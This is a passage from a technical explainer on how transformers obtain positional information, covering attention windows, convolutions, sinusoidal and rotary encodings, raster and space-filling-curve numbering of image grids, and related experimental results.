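A later full-attention layer can turn this similarity into scores that fall with distance if training aligns its query and key matrices. Dawes and colleagues studied models with 350 million parameters and found the pattern in the window layers' outputs even before training. It grew stronger with training and depth. The pattern was weak at first in the full-attention layers' attention scores and became clear during training. Smaller windows gave a stronger pattern and a lower loss. Models with large windows trained badly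 when the window layers, like the full-attention layers, had no positional encoding.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) argues that nearby vectors can also become similar with full causal attention. Dawes and colleagues note that its evidence came from sequences of about 30 tokens, and their formula explains why the effect would fade in longer ones. They also cite earlier probes that could recover absolute positions from models with full attention in every layer, but not from models that included window layers. This suggests that a causal mask mainly gives a model a token's distance from the start, while a window gives it the distance between nearby tokens.

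The overlap argument also works for images. If each patch averages a square of k by k patches around it, the similarity at offset (a, b) is about (1 − |a|/k)(1 − |b|/k) as long as the squares overlap. For k = 7 this gives 0.286 at offset (5, 0) and 0.245 at (3, 4), although both are at Euclidean distance 5. A square window therefore makes diagonal neighbours look slightly farther away than neighbours at the same distance along an axis. If the windows are non-overlapping blocks, shuffling the patches inside a block remains a symmetry, and the model learns only which patches share a block.

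### Convolutions and zero padding

The first step of a Vision Transformer is a convolution, but it moves a full patch width at a time, so it reveals nothing about how patches are arranged. An overlapping convolution does reveal their arrangement. If a front end combines each patch with its eight neighbours before attention, moving a patch changes the contents of several tokens, so the new image's tokens are no longer a reordering of the old ones.

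On the 14 by 14 grid with two dotted patches, each dot affects its own cell and the eight around it after one 3 by 3 convolution. These groups do not overlap when the dots are three or more cells apart along either axis. If the dots are also at least two cells from the edge, every such placement gives the same collection of tokens, so the pooled output of an unmasked transformer is the same for dots 3 cells apart as for dots 12.7 cells apart. With L convolutions, the dots stop interacting at a separation of 2L + 1 cells. Placing attention layers between the convolutions does not extend that range, because attention treats tokens with equal contents equally.

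The edge of the image provides a second signal. A 3 by 3 window centred on an edge cell extends beyond the image, and many networks fill the missing cells with zeros. If every cell in the image equals 1, a convolution that averages nine cells outputs 1 in the interior, 0.67 along the edges and 0.44 in the corners, so a blank image no longer produces identical tokens. Each further convolution carries the effect one cell inward. On the 14 by 14 grid it reaches the central cells after seven layers, and the tokens can then reflect their distance from the border. An averaging filter weights all nine cells equally, so mirrored cells still match, but a learned filter with unequal weights can give them different values.

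*Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image and video generator that relies on convolution and has no positional encodings. Three quarters of its attention layers use KDA, which reads the patches in raster order, row by row and frame by frame. Before each KDA update, a short three-dimensional convolution mixes every patch with its neighbours in height, width and time. The remaining layers use full attention in both directions, so any information about arrangement must come from the scan and the convolution.

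Ge and colleagues support their choice of a short convolution with an analysis of the language model Qwen3-4B. They looked for attention heads that use rotary encoding to pick out the token exactly n places back. The best head for each n did this for 98.5% of tokens at n = 1, 56% at n = 2 and 7% at n = 10. Precise offsets mattered only at short range, where a convolution can supply them directly.

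Chimera was trained on 5-second clips, but when it generated 30-second videos, its score on FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, worsened by only 6.5%. The score of Wan, an earlier model, worsened by more than 50%. This is good evidence that a video model can do without explicit encodings, at least for making plausible frames. It is weaker evidence about how well the model represents distance, since a frame can look right even if the model doesn't accurately represent how far apart two objects are. Because the scan and the convolution work together, the result also doesn't show how much each contributes.

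### Clues in the content

Even with separate patches and no mask, attention could use the content of a photograph to infer which patches are adjacent, for example from lines that continue from one patch into the next. One border of a 16×16-pixel patch has 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 48 numbers, so a query of length 64 can hold the right border of one patch and a key can hold the left border of another. Their dot product will tend to be high when the borders match.

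Such a head would still be permutation-equivariant, so it would find the same pairs if the patches were shuffled. It could help a model work out the original image, but not detect the shuffling. To work out the distance between patches that do not touch, the model would have to chain matches across several layers. This would fail in areas of clear sky or repeated pattern, where many borders match equally well.

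Results from text suggest that clues like these may not be enough. Grammar limits how a set of words can be arranged, but it was far from sufficient when Haviv and colleagues trained a fill-in-the-blank model that reads in both directions, without a causal mask. The model's perplexity was 147 without encodings and about 4 with any of the three encodings they tried. Image borders may be more informative than grammar, but a vision model without encodings could still answer many spatial questions by guessing from typical scenes, for example that a lamp is above a table. Testing the model on the same objects in different arrangements would show whether it is guessing or using spatial information.

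### What a causal mask reveals about an image

A vision-language model, which feeds tokens from an image encoder into a language model, often puts image patches in raster order and applies a causal mask to them. If the patch tokens contain no spatial information of their own, the mask can reveal at most each patch's number in that order. The difference between two patches' numbers does not always match their distance in the image. In a grid 14 patches wide, numbered from 0, patches 13 and 14 are consecutive but lie at opposite ends of neighbouring rows.

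To recover the distance, the model would have to convert patch numbers to rows and columns. The column is the remainder after dividing the patch number by the width of the grid, and Jerad and colleagues show that a mask alone cannot provide remainders for sequences of every length. On a fixed grid, a model could in principle memorise the column of each of the 196 patches, but towards the end of the grid it would need to separate signals such as 1/195 and 1/196, which differ by about 0.00003. The memorised columns would also be wrong for images of other widths. For example, patch 20 is in column 6 of a grid 14 patches wide, but in column 4 of a grid 16 patches wide.

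## Encoding position along a line

A positional encoding supplies position directly, whereas masks and windows reveal it as a side effect of restricting attention. The sinusoidal encoding, introduced in 2017, adds a vector of sines and cosines to each token's embedding before the first layer. Rotary encoding, introduced in 2021, uses the same kind of frequencies to rotate queries and keys inside the attention layers. The two encodings differ in how much distance information remains after the model applies its learned matrices.

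### The sinusoidal formula

Vaswani and colleagues gave position t a vector of d numbers, made up of d/2 pairs. Pair i contains

sin(ω_i t) and cos(ω_i t),  with ω_i = 10000^(−2i/d)

for i = 0, 1, ..., d/2 − 1. The model adds this vector to the token, so both must have the same length, which was 512 in the 2017 model. The frequency ω_i is an angle in radians per token. Each pair is a point on a circle, and it moves round the circle like a clock hand as t increases. The fastest pair completes a turn every 2π, or about 6.3, tokens. The others slow down by a constant factor from one pair to the next, and the slowest needs just over 60,000 tokens.

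With d = 8, for example, position 0 has the code (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and position 1 has (0.841, 0.540, 0.100, 0.995, 0.010, 1.000, 0.001, 1.000). Moving one position changes the first pair of values a lot and the last pair very little.

Vaswani and colleagues chose this function because they thought it would make attending by relative position easy to learn. Their reason was that, for a fixed offset k, the code at t + k is a linear function of the code at t. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* proves this with the addition formulas from trigonometry:

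sin ω(t + k) = sin ωt cos ωk + cos ωt sin ωk
cos ω(t + k) = cos ωt cos ωk − sin ωt sin ωk

The multipliers cos ωk and sin ωk depend on the offset k but not on the position t. Together they rotate the pair by the angle ωk, so moving k places has the same effect on the code from any starting position.

This was a hypothesis about learning, and the 2017 experiments showed no advantage for the sinusoidal version over a table of learned position vectors, which gave nearly identical translation results. Vaswani and colleagues kept the sinusoidal version because it might work on sequences longer than those in training. Its formula gives a code for every position, including those beyond the last row of a learned table.

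### The distance between two codes

The dot product of two codes shows how similar they are. For one pair, at positions s and t,

sin ωs sin ωt + cos ωs cos ωt = cos ω(s − t)

Adding up the pairs and writing Δ for the offset gives the similarity kernel, the dot product of two codes as a function of the offset between their positions:

K(Δ) = Σ cos(ω_i Δ)

The code distance is the Euclidean distance between the two codes. Each pair has length 1, because sin² + cos² = 1, so every code has squared length d/2. The squared code distance is therefore d/2 + d/2 − 2K(Δ), or

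D²(Δ) = 2 Σ (1 − cos ω_i Δ)

The codes for positions 5 and 8 are thus as far apart as those for positions 1,005 and 1,008. But a larger offset does not necessarily give a larger code distance, because each term in the formula rises from 0 to 4 and falls back to 0 as its pair completes a turn.

Eight dimensions are few enough to see what goes wrong. The frequencies are then 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and each contributes to the squared code distance as follows:

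| Offset | ω = 1 | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.919 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3.980 | 0.089 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 4.07 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.349 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.43 |
| 63 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 0.004 | 0.42 |

Two tokens six steps apart have codes that are closer together than those of direct neighbours. After six steps, the fastest sine-cosine pair is almost back where it started, and the second pair has not turned far enough to compensate. After 63 steps, the fastest pair has made almost exactly ten turns and the second almost exactly one, so the distance between the codes is even smaller.

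### What more frequencies change

With 512 dimensions, there are 256 frequencies, each about 3.5% lower than the one before. When one pair of dimensions returns to its starting angle, the pairs with neighbouring frequencies are at slightly different angles, which smooths out most of the false matches between distant positions.

| Offset | Squared code distance | Code distance | Relative to one step |
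|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 3.71 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 9.41 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 136 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 164 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| 63 | 262 | 16.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 288 | 17.0 | 4.6 |

The offsets are now almost entirely in the right order. Code distance grows with every step up to an offset of 43. The squared distance, which is around 250 by then, falls by only about 0.02 from 43 to 44 and about 0.10 from 49 to 50.

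However, the scale is heavily compressed, so a hundred steps give only 4.6 times the code distance of one step. Pairs that have turned through a large angle add about 2 each to the squared distance on average, while pairs that have barely moved add almost nothing. Because the frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, doubling the offset turns about 19 more pairs through a large angle and adds about 38.5 to the squared distance. Going from 10 to 20 tokens therefore changes the squared distance about as much as going from 100 to 200. This may suit language, where the difference between one word and two often matters more than the difference between 100 and 101, but it is less suitable for measuring lengths.

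Even the 512-dimensional code can't be proportional to distance over an unlimited range. All its vectors have length √256 = 16, so no two can be more than 32 apart. At 3.71 per step, a proportional code would pass 32 at the ninth step. The same argument applies to any code whose vectors all have the same length.

Exact proportionality fails even for three consecutive positions. If the codes of neighbours are a distance c apart and the outer two are 2c apart, all three codes must lie on a straight line. But the codes also lie on a sphere, which a straight line meets in at most two points. The distance between codes can therefore be only nearly proportional to the distance between positions, and only over a limited range. For example, a single sine-cosine pair with ω = 0.001 is within 0.05% of proportional up to 100 tokens, but moving one token changes the code by only 0.001.

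*Rethinking positional encoding* (Zheng, Ramasinghe and Lucey, 2021) describes a related trade-off in small networks that take coordinates as input and reproduce a signal such as an image. The trade-off is between a code's rank, roughly the number of independent directions its vectors span, and how well the code preserves distance. A higher rank helps a network memorise its training points, while better distance preservation helps it fill in the values between them. A single sine wave preserves distance well but spans only two directions. A square wave preserves distance even better, because the similarity between its codes falls in a straight line over half a period. Since the code vectors have a fixed length, the squared distance between them then grows in proportion to the offset. But a square wave contains infinitely many frequencies, so no finite set of sines and cosines can reproduce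 it exactly.

The dot product also loses direction. Because cos(−x) = cos(x), a token three places before another has the same similarity to it as one three places after. This matters for named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. As *TENER* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2019) points out, words before "Inc." are probably part of a company's name, but words after it usually are not.

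The codes still contain the direction, since moving forward and moving backward rotate each pair in opposite ways. Attention could recover the direction with suitable weights, because it applies those weights to the codes before taking their dot product.

### Content and position in the attention score

Write the token at position i as u_i + p_i, where u_i is its content and p_i its position code, both as rows. Write M for the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of the learned query and key matrices. Before the scaling by a square root, the first layer's score between positions i and j is

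(u_i + p_i) M (u_j + p_j)ᵀ = u_i M u_jᵀ + u_i M p_jᵀ + p_i M u_jᵀ + p_i M p_jᵀ

The first term compares contents. The second can make a word attend to a particular place, such as the start of the text, and the third can make a place attend to a particular kind of word. Only the last term contains both positions, so the score can depend on the offset only through that term. In *Position Information in Transformers*, Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) note that vectors added to the input act directly only on the first layer. Later layers receive the position information mixed into the earlier layers' output.

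*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways of rewriting this expansion. Dai and colleagues replaced the key's position code with a sinusoidal code for the offset, and the query's position code with learned vectors. Raffel and colleagues kept only the content term and added a learned number to it. Ke and colleagues found little correlation between words and absolute positions in the two mixed terms, which suggests dropping those terms. But He and colleagues kept the mixed terms and put relative codes in them, arguing that relative position can't be fully modelled any other way. These two views are compatible, since a word's attention to another word may not depend on whether that word is at position 40, but may depend strongly on whether it comes just before.

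Yan and colleagues looked at the last term, p_i M p_jᵀ. The plain dot product p_i p_jᵀ tends to fall as the offset grows, though not steadily. When they replaced M with two random matrices and plotted the result, it had no clear pattern. They concluded that the projection into queries and keys destroys the code's information about distance.

For example, suppose M keeps the sine of a pair with ω = 1 and discards the cosine. The term is then sin i sin j, which equals 0 for positions 0 and 1 but 0.765 for positions 1 and 2, although the positions are one step apart in both cases.

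More generally, let M act on one pair through a 2 by 2 block with rows (a, b) and (c, e). Twice the resulting term is

(a + e) cos ω(i − j) + (b − c) sin ω(i − j) + (e − a) cos ω(i + j) + (b + c) sin ω(i + j)

The first two parts depend on the offset, and the last two on the sum of the positions. The last two disappear only if a = e and b = −c, which makes the block a rotation multiplied by a constant. For M to preserve dependence on the offset alone, its entries that mix two different frequencies must also be zero. For a 512-dimensional code, M has 262,144 entries, but the matrices that meet these conditions have only 512 free parameters, so a random matrix will almost certainly not meet them.

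But training doesn't choose matrices at random, and Yan and colleagues did not plot trained ones. Their result shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee the distance pattern will survive, but it doesn't show that trained models lose it. If the blocks of M are rotations by suitable angles, the term becomes a sum of cos ω(i − j − k) and is largest when i − j equals a chosen signed offset k. The head can then favor a particular distance and direction, as Vaswani and colleagues hoped the model would learn to do. A head with queries and keys of length 64 can apply these rotations to at most 32 of the 256 frequencies, because each rotation uses two dimensions.

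Yan and colleagues' own remedy was to put the offset directly into the score. They replaced the expansion with

q_i k_jᵀ + q_i r_{i−j}ᵀ + **u** k_jᵀ + **v** r_{i−j}ᵀ

where r_{i−j} is a sinusoidal code for the offset, and **u** and **v** are learned vectors (**u** is unrelated to the content vectors u_i). The second term lets each query prefer certain offsets, and the fourth is a preference shared by all queries. Reversing the offset changes the sign of every sine in r but of none of its cosines, so the score can distinguish left from right. The resulting model outperformed the recurrent networks then standard for the task on a set of two English and four Chinese datasets. It also dropped the scaling by a square root to make attention sharper, so the improvement can't be credited to the relative code alone.

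### Rotary encoding

Su and colleagues started by requiring that the dot product of a query q at position m and a key k at position n, after encoding, depend only on q, k and the offset n − m.

Suppose queries and keys are two-dimensional. When their positions m and n are equal, the offset is zero, so a given query and key must have the same score at every position. The simplest way to ensure this is for the encoding to rotate the vectors without changing their lengths. The angle between the encoded vectors can then depend only on their original angle and the offset, so each step along the line must add the same rotation, θ. The encoding therefore rotates a vector at position m by mθ.

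For longer vectors, Su and colleagues split the d coordinates of a query or key into d/2 pairs and gave each pair its own angle θ_i, using the 2017 frequencies. Write R_m for the matrix that carries out all the rotations for position m, treating q and k as columns. Its transpose rotates backwards by the same angles, so

(R_m q)ᵀ(R_n k) = qᵀ R_{n−m} k

Shifting both tokens by 100 places leaves the score unchanged for any q and k. The rotation avoids the problem that Yan and colleagues identified because it comes after the learned projections. The matrices W_Q and W_K still determine q and k, but no learned matrix comes between the two rotations.

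*Rotary Embeddings*, a guide by the research group EleutherAI, describes rotary encoding as multiplying where the sinusoidal code adds. The rotation mixes the two coordinates of each pair, whereas the sinusoidal code adds a separate number to each coordinate. In EleutherAI's 2021 tests on models with about 150 million parameters, perplexity was 15.78 with rotary encoding, 16.46 with a learned relative bias and 16.59 with learned position vectors. The order was the same at about 1.5 billion parameters. With optimised code, rotary encoding typically added 1–3% to computing time.

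Rotary encoding also applies the rotation inside the attention layers, so later layers do not depend on what remains of a position signal added at the input. Raschka contrasts GPT-2, which adds a position vector once, with the 2026 model MiniMax-M3, which applies rotary encoding in each block.

### Why rotary attention need not fall with distance

Su and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the size of the dot product under rotary encoding. The bound tends to fall as tokens move apart, but the dot product itself doesn't have to. They argued that it does shrink with distance, matching the intuition that distant words are less closely connected. The claim still appears in recent work such as *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), which attributes a "long-term decay property" to the choice of frequencies.

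The score of a single pair makes this clear. Let α be the angle from the query to the key before rotation, and r = n − m the offset. The pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(θr + α)

The contents of the two tokens determine α. If α = 0, the contribution is largest at r = 0 and at first falls as r moves away from 0 in either direction. If α = 3θ, it is largest when the key is three places before the query. If α is 180 degrees and θ is 0.01 radians, the contribution is lowest at r = 0 and rises until the tokens are 314 places apart.

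Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove more generally that for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, some key gives its largest score at exactly that distance. This key is a copy of the query with each pair of coordinates rotated to cancel the rotation that the encoding applies at that distance.

They also show that if the coordinates of queries and keys are independent standard normal numbers, the expected score is zero at every distance. The score's typical size doesn't fall with distance either, because rotating such a random vector leaves its distribution unchanged. The plots that show decay usually set every coordinate of the query and key to 1. Each pair of coordinates then contributes 2 cos θr, so the total is twice the sinusoidal similarity kernel. The decay in those plots therefore comes from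 using identical vectors.

Trained models use this freedom. In Google's language model Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found heads that attend almost entirely to the previous token or to the current one, regardless of content. These heads rely on the fastest pairs, where one step changes the angle most. In other heads, the largest query and key components are mostly in the slowest pairs, which position barely affects, so they can be used to compare content over long distances.

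If the slow pairs mainly carry content, removing their rotation should do no harm. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training two-billion-parameter models with the slowest quarter of the rotations removed. On text from Wikipedia, perplexity was 4.441, against 4.463 with full rotary encoding and 4.859 with no encoding. On a second dataset, it was practically equal, at 6.442 with the reduced version and 6.443 with the full one. The differences between the full and reduced versions are small and come from texts of about 8,000 tokens, but they are evidence against the idea that the slowest rotations are needed to weaken distant connections.

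In a long enough text, even the slow pairs become sensitive to position. With the usual base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens, so a content match can fail because of how far apart the tokens are. Llama 3 slows these pairs by using a base of 500,000. A larger base extends the usable range, but the range is still limited. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives limits on the base that also account for a model's depth and numerical precision.

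Other models also provide evidence against automatic decay. *HoPE* (2024) measured attention patterns under three encodings, including rotary, and found a U-shaped pattern in which attention fell over nearby tokens but was high again for the first tokens of the text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a decay effect in a simplified case with one pair of coordinates, but the effect is much weaker than that of a mask that explicitly reduces scores with distance. Over several layers, the causal mask also counteracts this decay by increasing the influence of early tokens.

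Shen, Yin and colleagues suggest in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* that decay breaks down beyond the training length because many queries and keys start at obtuse angles to each other. That fits the single-pair formula, where an angle α near 180 degrees makes the contribution rise with distance. *ID-Align* (2025) accepts that decay can't be proved for normally distributed vectors and instead measures it on query-key pairs from a model. Such measurement is the right way to settle the question for a particular model. A designer who needs attention to fall with distance can use an explicit penalty such as ALiBi's.

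### Comparing codes with the positions in a text

Cirrincione asks how well an encoding matches the way word use changes along a text. The first word of an English sentence is often a determiner, for example, and later places have different typical words. For each place i, Cirrincione counts how often every word occurs there, which gives a distribution μ_i. The Hellinger distance d_H compares two such distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and √2 if they have no words in common. The stress of an encoding is then

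Σ (‖p_i − p_j‖ − d_H(μ_i, μ_j))² / Σ d_H(μ_i, μ_j)²

summed over all pairs of places. A stress of zero means that every code distance equals the corresponding Hellinger distance. Cirrincione measured five encodings with 768 dimensions on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (short sentences, up to 128 tokens) and IMDB (long reviews, cut to 256 tokens):

| Encoding | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the word distributions | about 0 | about 0 |
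| ALiBi | 0.563 | 3.051 |
| Sinusoidal | 272 | 1,134 |
| Rotary | 279 | 1,140 |
| Random vectors | 1,337 | 4,618 |

The sinusoidal and rotary results differ by less than 3%, and Cirrincione attributes this similarity to their shared frequencies. Stress does not measure whether the rotation comes before or after the learned projections, which is the main practical difference between the two encodings.

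The large stress values mostly reflect the size of the vectors. Cirrincione states that stress lies between 0 and 1, but the formula has no upper limit. Hellinger distances never exceed √2, while a 768-dimensional sinusoidal code has length 19.6. If every code distance were 17.5 times its target, the stress would be 16.5², or 272, even though dividing the codes by 17.5 would make the match perfect. An encoding that gave every position the zero vector would contain no position information, yet its stress would be exactly 1, which is better than ALiBi's on IMDB.

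Results on an artificial text support this reading. Increasing the sinusoidal code from 16 to 128 dimensions multiplied its squared length by 8 and its stress by 8.4, from 2.248 to 18.98. A fair comparison would first rescale each encoding to fit as well as possible.

Cirrincione also reports how often the nearer of two places has the more distant code, a measure that doesn't depend on scale. On SST-2, this happened in 25.4% of comparisons for the position vectors of a pretrained BERT and in 48.2% for a BERT trained briefly from scratch, close to the 50% expected by chance. It also happened in 22.0% of comparisons for the encoding fitted to the text, although that encoding has almost no stress. So the word distributions do not always become less alike as places get farther apart, and matching them perfectly is a different goal from representing distance in tokens.

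A test by Cirrincione also bears on Yan and colleagues' question about learned matrices. Passing the sinusoidal code through the query and key matrices of pretrained BERT gave a stress of about 5,000 at layer 3, between 1,100 and 1,900 at layers 4 to 11, and about 2,500 at layer 12. The matrices clearly change the code's distances, but the stress values again mix changes of scale with changes of shape. BERT also learned its own position vectors, so its matrices were never trained on a sinusoidal code. Cirrincione warns that lower stress need not mean better accuracy, so the measurements don't show which encoding a model should use.

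### What a line code fixes and what it leaves to training

The formula of a line code fixes:

- the sinusoidal code distance for every offset, before any learned matrix acts on it;
- the maximum code distance, which is 2√(d/2) for a sinusoidal code of d dimensions;
- the speed at which each pair turns, and so the offsets at which it returns to its starting angle;
- in rotary encoding, that a given query and key have the same score wherever they are, as long as the offset between them is the same.

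Training determines:

- whether attention preserves the sinusoidal code's distance pattern;
- whether a head distinguishes a token before the query from one after it;
- which offsets a head favours, and whether its scores fall with distance;
- how much position counts compared with content;
- how well the model uses offsets larger than any in its training texts.

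## Numbering the cells of a grid as a line

To use a line code on an image, a program has to give each patch a single number. The usual choice is raster order, which numbers the cells left to right along each row, from the top row down. In a grid W cells wide, the cell in row i and column j gets the number iW + j, with rows and columns counted from 0. The program then looks up the code for that number, as it would for a word's position in a sentence.

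### What raster order does to distance

On a 14 by 14 grid, moving one cell to the right adds 1 to the number, moving one cell down adds 14, and going from the end of one row to the start of the next adds only 1. The sinusoidal code distance depends only on the difference between two numbers, so it inherits these distortions. With 512 dimensions, the results are:

| Two cells | Distance in the grid | Difference in number | Code distance |
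|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| One above the other | 1 | 14 | 13.3 |
| At opposite ends of one row | 13 | 13 | 13.2 |
| End of one row, start of the next | 13.04 | 1 | 3.7 |

The cell directly below is farther away in code than any cell in the same row.

Rescaling the code would not fix this, because the same difference between cell numbers can stand for two different offsets. A difference of 15 can mean one row down and one column right (a distance of 1.4 cells) or two rows down and 13 columns left (a distance of 13.2 cells). Rotary encoding has the same problem when it uses raster numbers.

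A third dimension makes the distortion worse. In a cube with 14 cells along each side, one step across adds 1 to the cell's number, one step down adds 14 and one step in depth adds 196. The three steps are equally long, but their code distances are 3.7, 13.3 and about 18. The last cell of one layer and the first cell of the next have consecutive numbers but are 18.4 cells apart.

### A limit on every numbering

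In any numbering of the cells of an n by n grid from 1 to n² (with n at least 2), some pair of cells that share an edge will have numbers at least n apart, so no numbering can bring all neighbours close together.

To prove this, fill in the cells in numerical order and stop just before the first row or column is complete. Suppose the next cell, number k, would complete a row. (The argument for a column is the same.) Every other cell in that row is already full, so each of the other n − 1 columns contains a full cell. None of these columns is complete, so each contains an empty cell directly above or below a full one. In the remaining column, cell k is empty and has a full neighbour in its row.

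This gives n empty cells, one per column, each next to a full cell. Empty cells are numbered k or higher, so the highest-numbered of these n cells is numbered at least k + n − 1. Its full neighbour is numbered at most k − 1, so their numbers differ by at least n.

Raster order places neighbouring cells at most n positions apart. Other numberings can change which neighbours end up far apart, and how many, but none can lower this maximum.

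A simpler argument gives a lower limit for the cube. Its 14³ cells are numbered from 0 to 2,743, and a path between any two cells needs at most 39 steps. A shortest path from cell 0 to cell 2,743 must therefore include a step that changes the number by at least 71.

### Space-filling curves

A space-filling curve is a continuous path that passes through every point of a square. Giuseppe Peano described the first one in 1890, and David Hilbert another in 1891. On a finite grid, the name also covers various orders for visiting the cells:

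- The snake curve follows raster order but reverses every second row.
- The zig-zag curve runs back and forth along diagonals, as in the JPEG image format.
- Morton order interleaves the binary digits of the column and row. Column 3 (11) and row 2 (10) give 1110, or 14.
- The Hilbert curve divides the square into quarters, visits them one after another, and treats each quarter in the same way.

For a 16 by 16 grid, the worst cases are:

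| Numbering | Largest difference between cells sharing an edge | Largest distance between consecutive cells |
|---|---|---|
| Raster | 16 | 15.0 |
| Snake | 31 | 1 |
| Zig-zag | 30 | 1.4 |
| Morton | 86 | 15.0 |
| Hilbert | 213 | 1 |

Consecutive cells on a Hilbert curve always touch, and each successive block of 16 numbers fills a 4 by 4 square. But the first and last quarters of the grid that the curve visits are side by side, so neighboring cells across their shared border can have very different numbers, such as 21 and 234.

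*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* combines several curves in a method called VIOLIN, so that one curve can make up for another's gaps. If π(i) is the number of patch i along a curve, the mask for that curve is

M_ij = γ^|π(i) − π(j)|

where γ is a learned number between 0 and 1. VIOLIN averages the masks of eight curves: snake, zig-zag, Morton (which the paper calls Peano), Hilbert, and the same four with rows and columns swapped. It then multiplies the attention scores by this average before softmax.

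The two neighbours numbered 21 and 234 show why averaging helps. With γ = 0.98, the Hilbert mask for this pair is 0.014. On the swapped Hilbert curve their numbers are consecutive, so the mask is 0.98, and the average of the two is about 0.5. However, multiplying by the mask moves scores towards zero, so a distant patch with a negative score gets more attention than before.

VIOLIN helped most with small models and little data. It raised the accuracy of a 5-million-parameter model that treated every pixel as a token from 60.8% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On a group of tasks such as counting objects and judging depth, with 1,000 training examples each, it raised the average accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model from 57.0% to 61.9%.

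On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, VIOLIN raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.0% for the smallest model and from 79.8% to 80.7% for the next size up. The curves account for only about half of these gains, because the VIOLIN models also averaged their patch outputs instead of using a class token, and averaging alone gave 72.6% and 80.2%. For the 86-million-parameter model, the total gain was 0.1 points.

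It is also unclear how much the choice of curves matters. The paper attributes the gains on counting and depth tasks to using several curves, but Morton order and its swapped version alone scored 61.6%, compared with 61.9% for the full set. On ImageNet, a mask based on raster order reached 80.5%, one based on Manhattan distance in the grid 80.4%, and one based on Hilbert curves 79.9%. A random order prevented the model from learning anything useful, so some structure matters, but ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same whether the mask distorted vertical distances or represented them correctly. These models also kept their learned position embeddings, which gave them another source of spatial information.

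### Why a learned table can recover the grid

Experiments with the original Vision Transformer suggest that raster numbering does no harm. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained versions with different encodings, then fitted a linear classifier to each model's frozen outputs using five ImageNet photographs per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without an encoding, 64.2% with a learned vector for each raster number, 64.0% with separate learned vectors for rows and columns, and 64.0% with a relative encoding based on differences between raster numbers.

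The learned table did well because it stored a separate vector for each patch and used the raster number only to look that vector up, so it did not really encode position along a line. Because the vectors started with no spatial pattern, numbering the patches along a Hilbert curve, or even at random, would have worked just as well, provided every image used the same numbering. Training could move each patch's vector closer to those of the patches above and below it as easily as to those on either side.

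Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches ended up with similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. They gave this as the reason that hand-designed 2D versions brought no improvement. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the learned tables of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-2.5, using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors in a plane. They found distinct rows and columns, which shows that the tables contain the grid's layout. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the plots do not show how accurately the tables represent distance.

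The relative encoding is a better test of raster distortion, because all pairs of patches whose numbers differ by the same amount must share a vector. A 14 by 14 grid has 729 different two-dimensional offsets but only 391 differences between raster numbers, so some offsets share a vector. The model can still learn that a difference of 14 means "directly below", since each difference has its own vector. The remaining ambiguity had no visible effect on classification.

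Fixed sinusoidal codes do not change during training, so the codes for patches 13 and 14 stay 3.7 apart. The model's learned matrices could compensate in principle. The 196 codes are linearly independent, so in exact arithmetic some matrix would convert them into any other table of codes. But training is unlikely to find a matrix that reproduces the sharp break at the end of every row. No sine-cosine pair turns by more than one radian between consecutive numbers, so such a matrix would have to magnify very small differences between codes.

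Classifying photographs is also a weak test of spatial information. A patch of fur or a wheel is often enough to identify the label wherever it appears, and removing the encoding entirely lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest the scores were also similar because a 14 by 14 grid of patches is much easier to learn than a 224 by 224 grid of pixels.

The difference between 1D and 2D encodings can be small even with fixed codes. *2D Rotary Position Embedding for Scene Text Recognition with Transformers* (2026) compares encodings for reading words in photographs. Average accuracy was 86.2% with a 1D sinusoidal encoding and 86.6% with a 2D one. With rotary encodings, it was 86.5% in 1D and 86.8% in 2D. These runs used a shortened training schedule. Reading a word also mostly means following a line, so the task may not expose much of the distortion.

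A learned table of position vectors also depends on the grid keeping the same shape. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues moved a trained model to larger images, they had to interpolate the vectors according to their places in the original image. They say this adjustment and the cutting of images into patches are the only points where they built in two-dimensional structure by hand.

### Grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark

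The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a stricter test. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might reflect a shape or make objects fall. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid, and the answer is wrong if even one cell is wrong.

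*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites direct evidence from an earlier study by Yudong Xu and others that raster order distorts distance. In that study, language models that read the grids in raster order did significantly worse on horizontal movement and filling tasks after the grids were rotated 90 degrees. The rotation preserves every distance in the puzzle, but horizontal neighbours, which had consecutive numbers, become vertical neighbours whose numbers differ by the length of a row.

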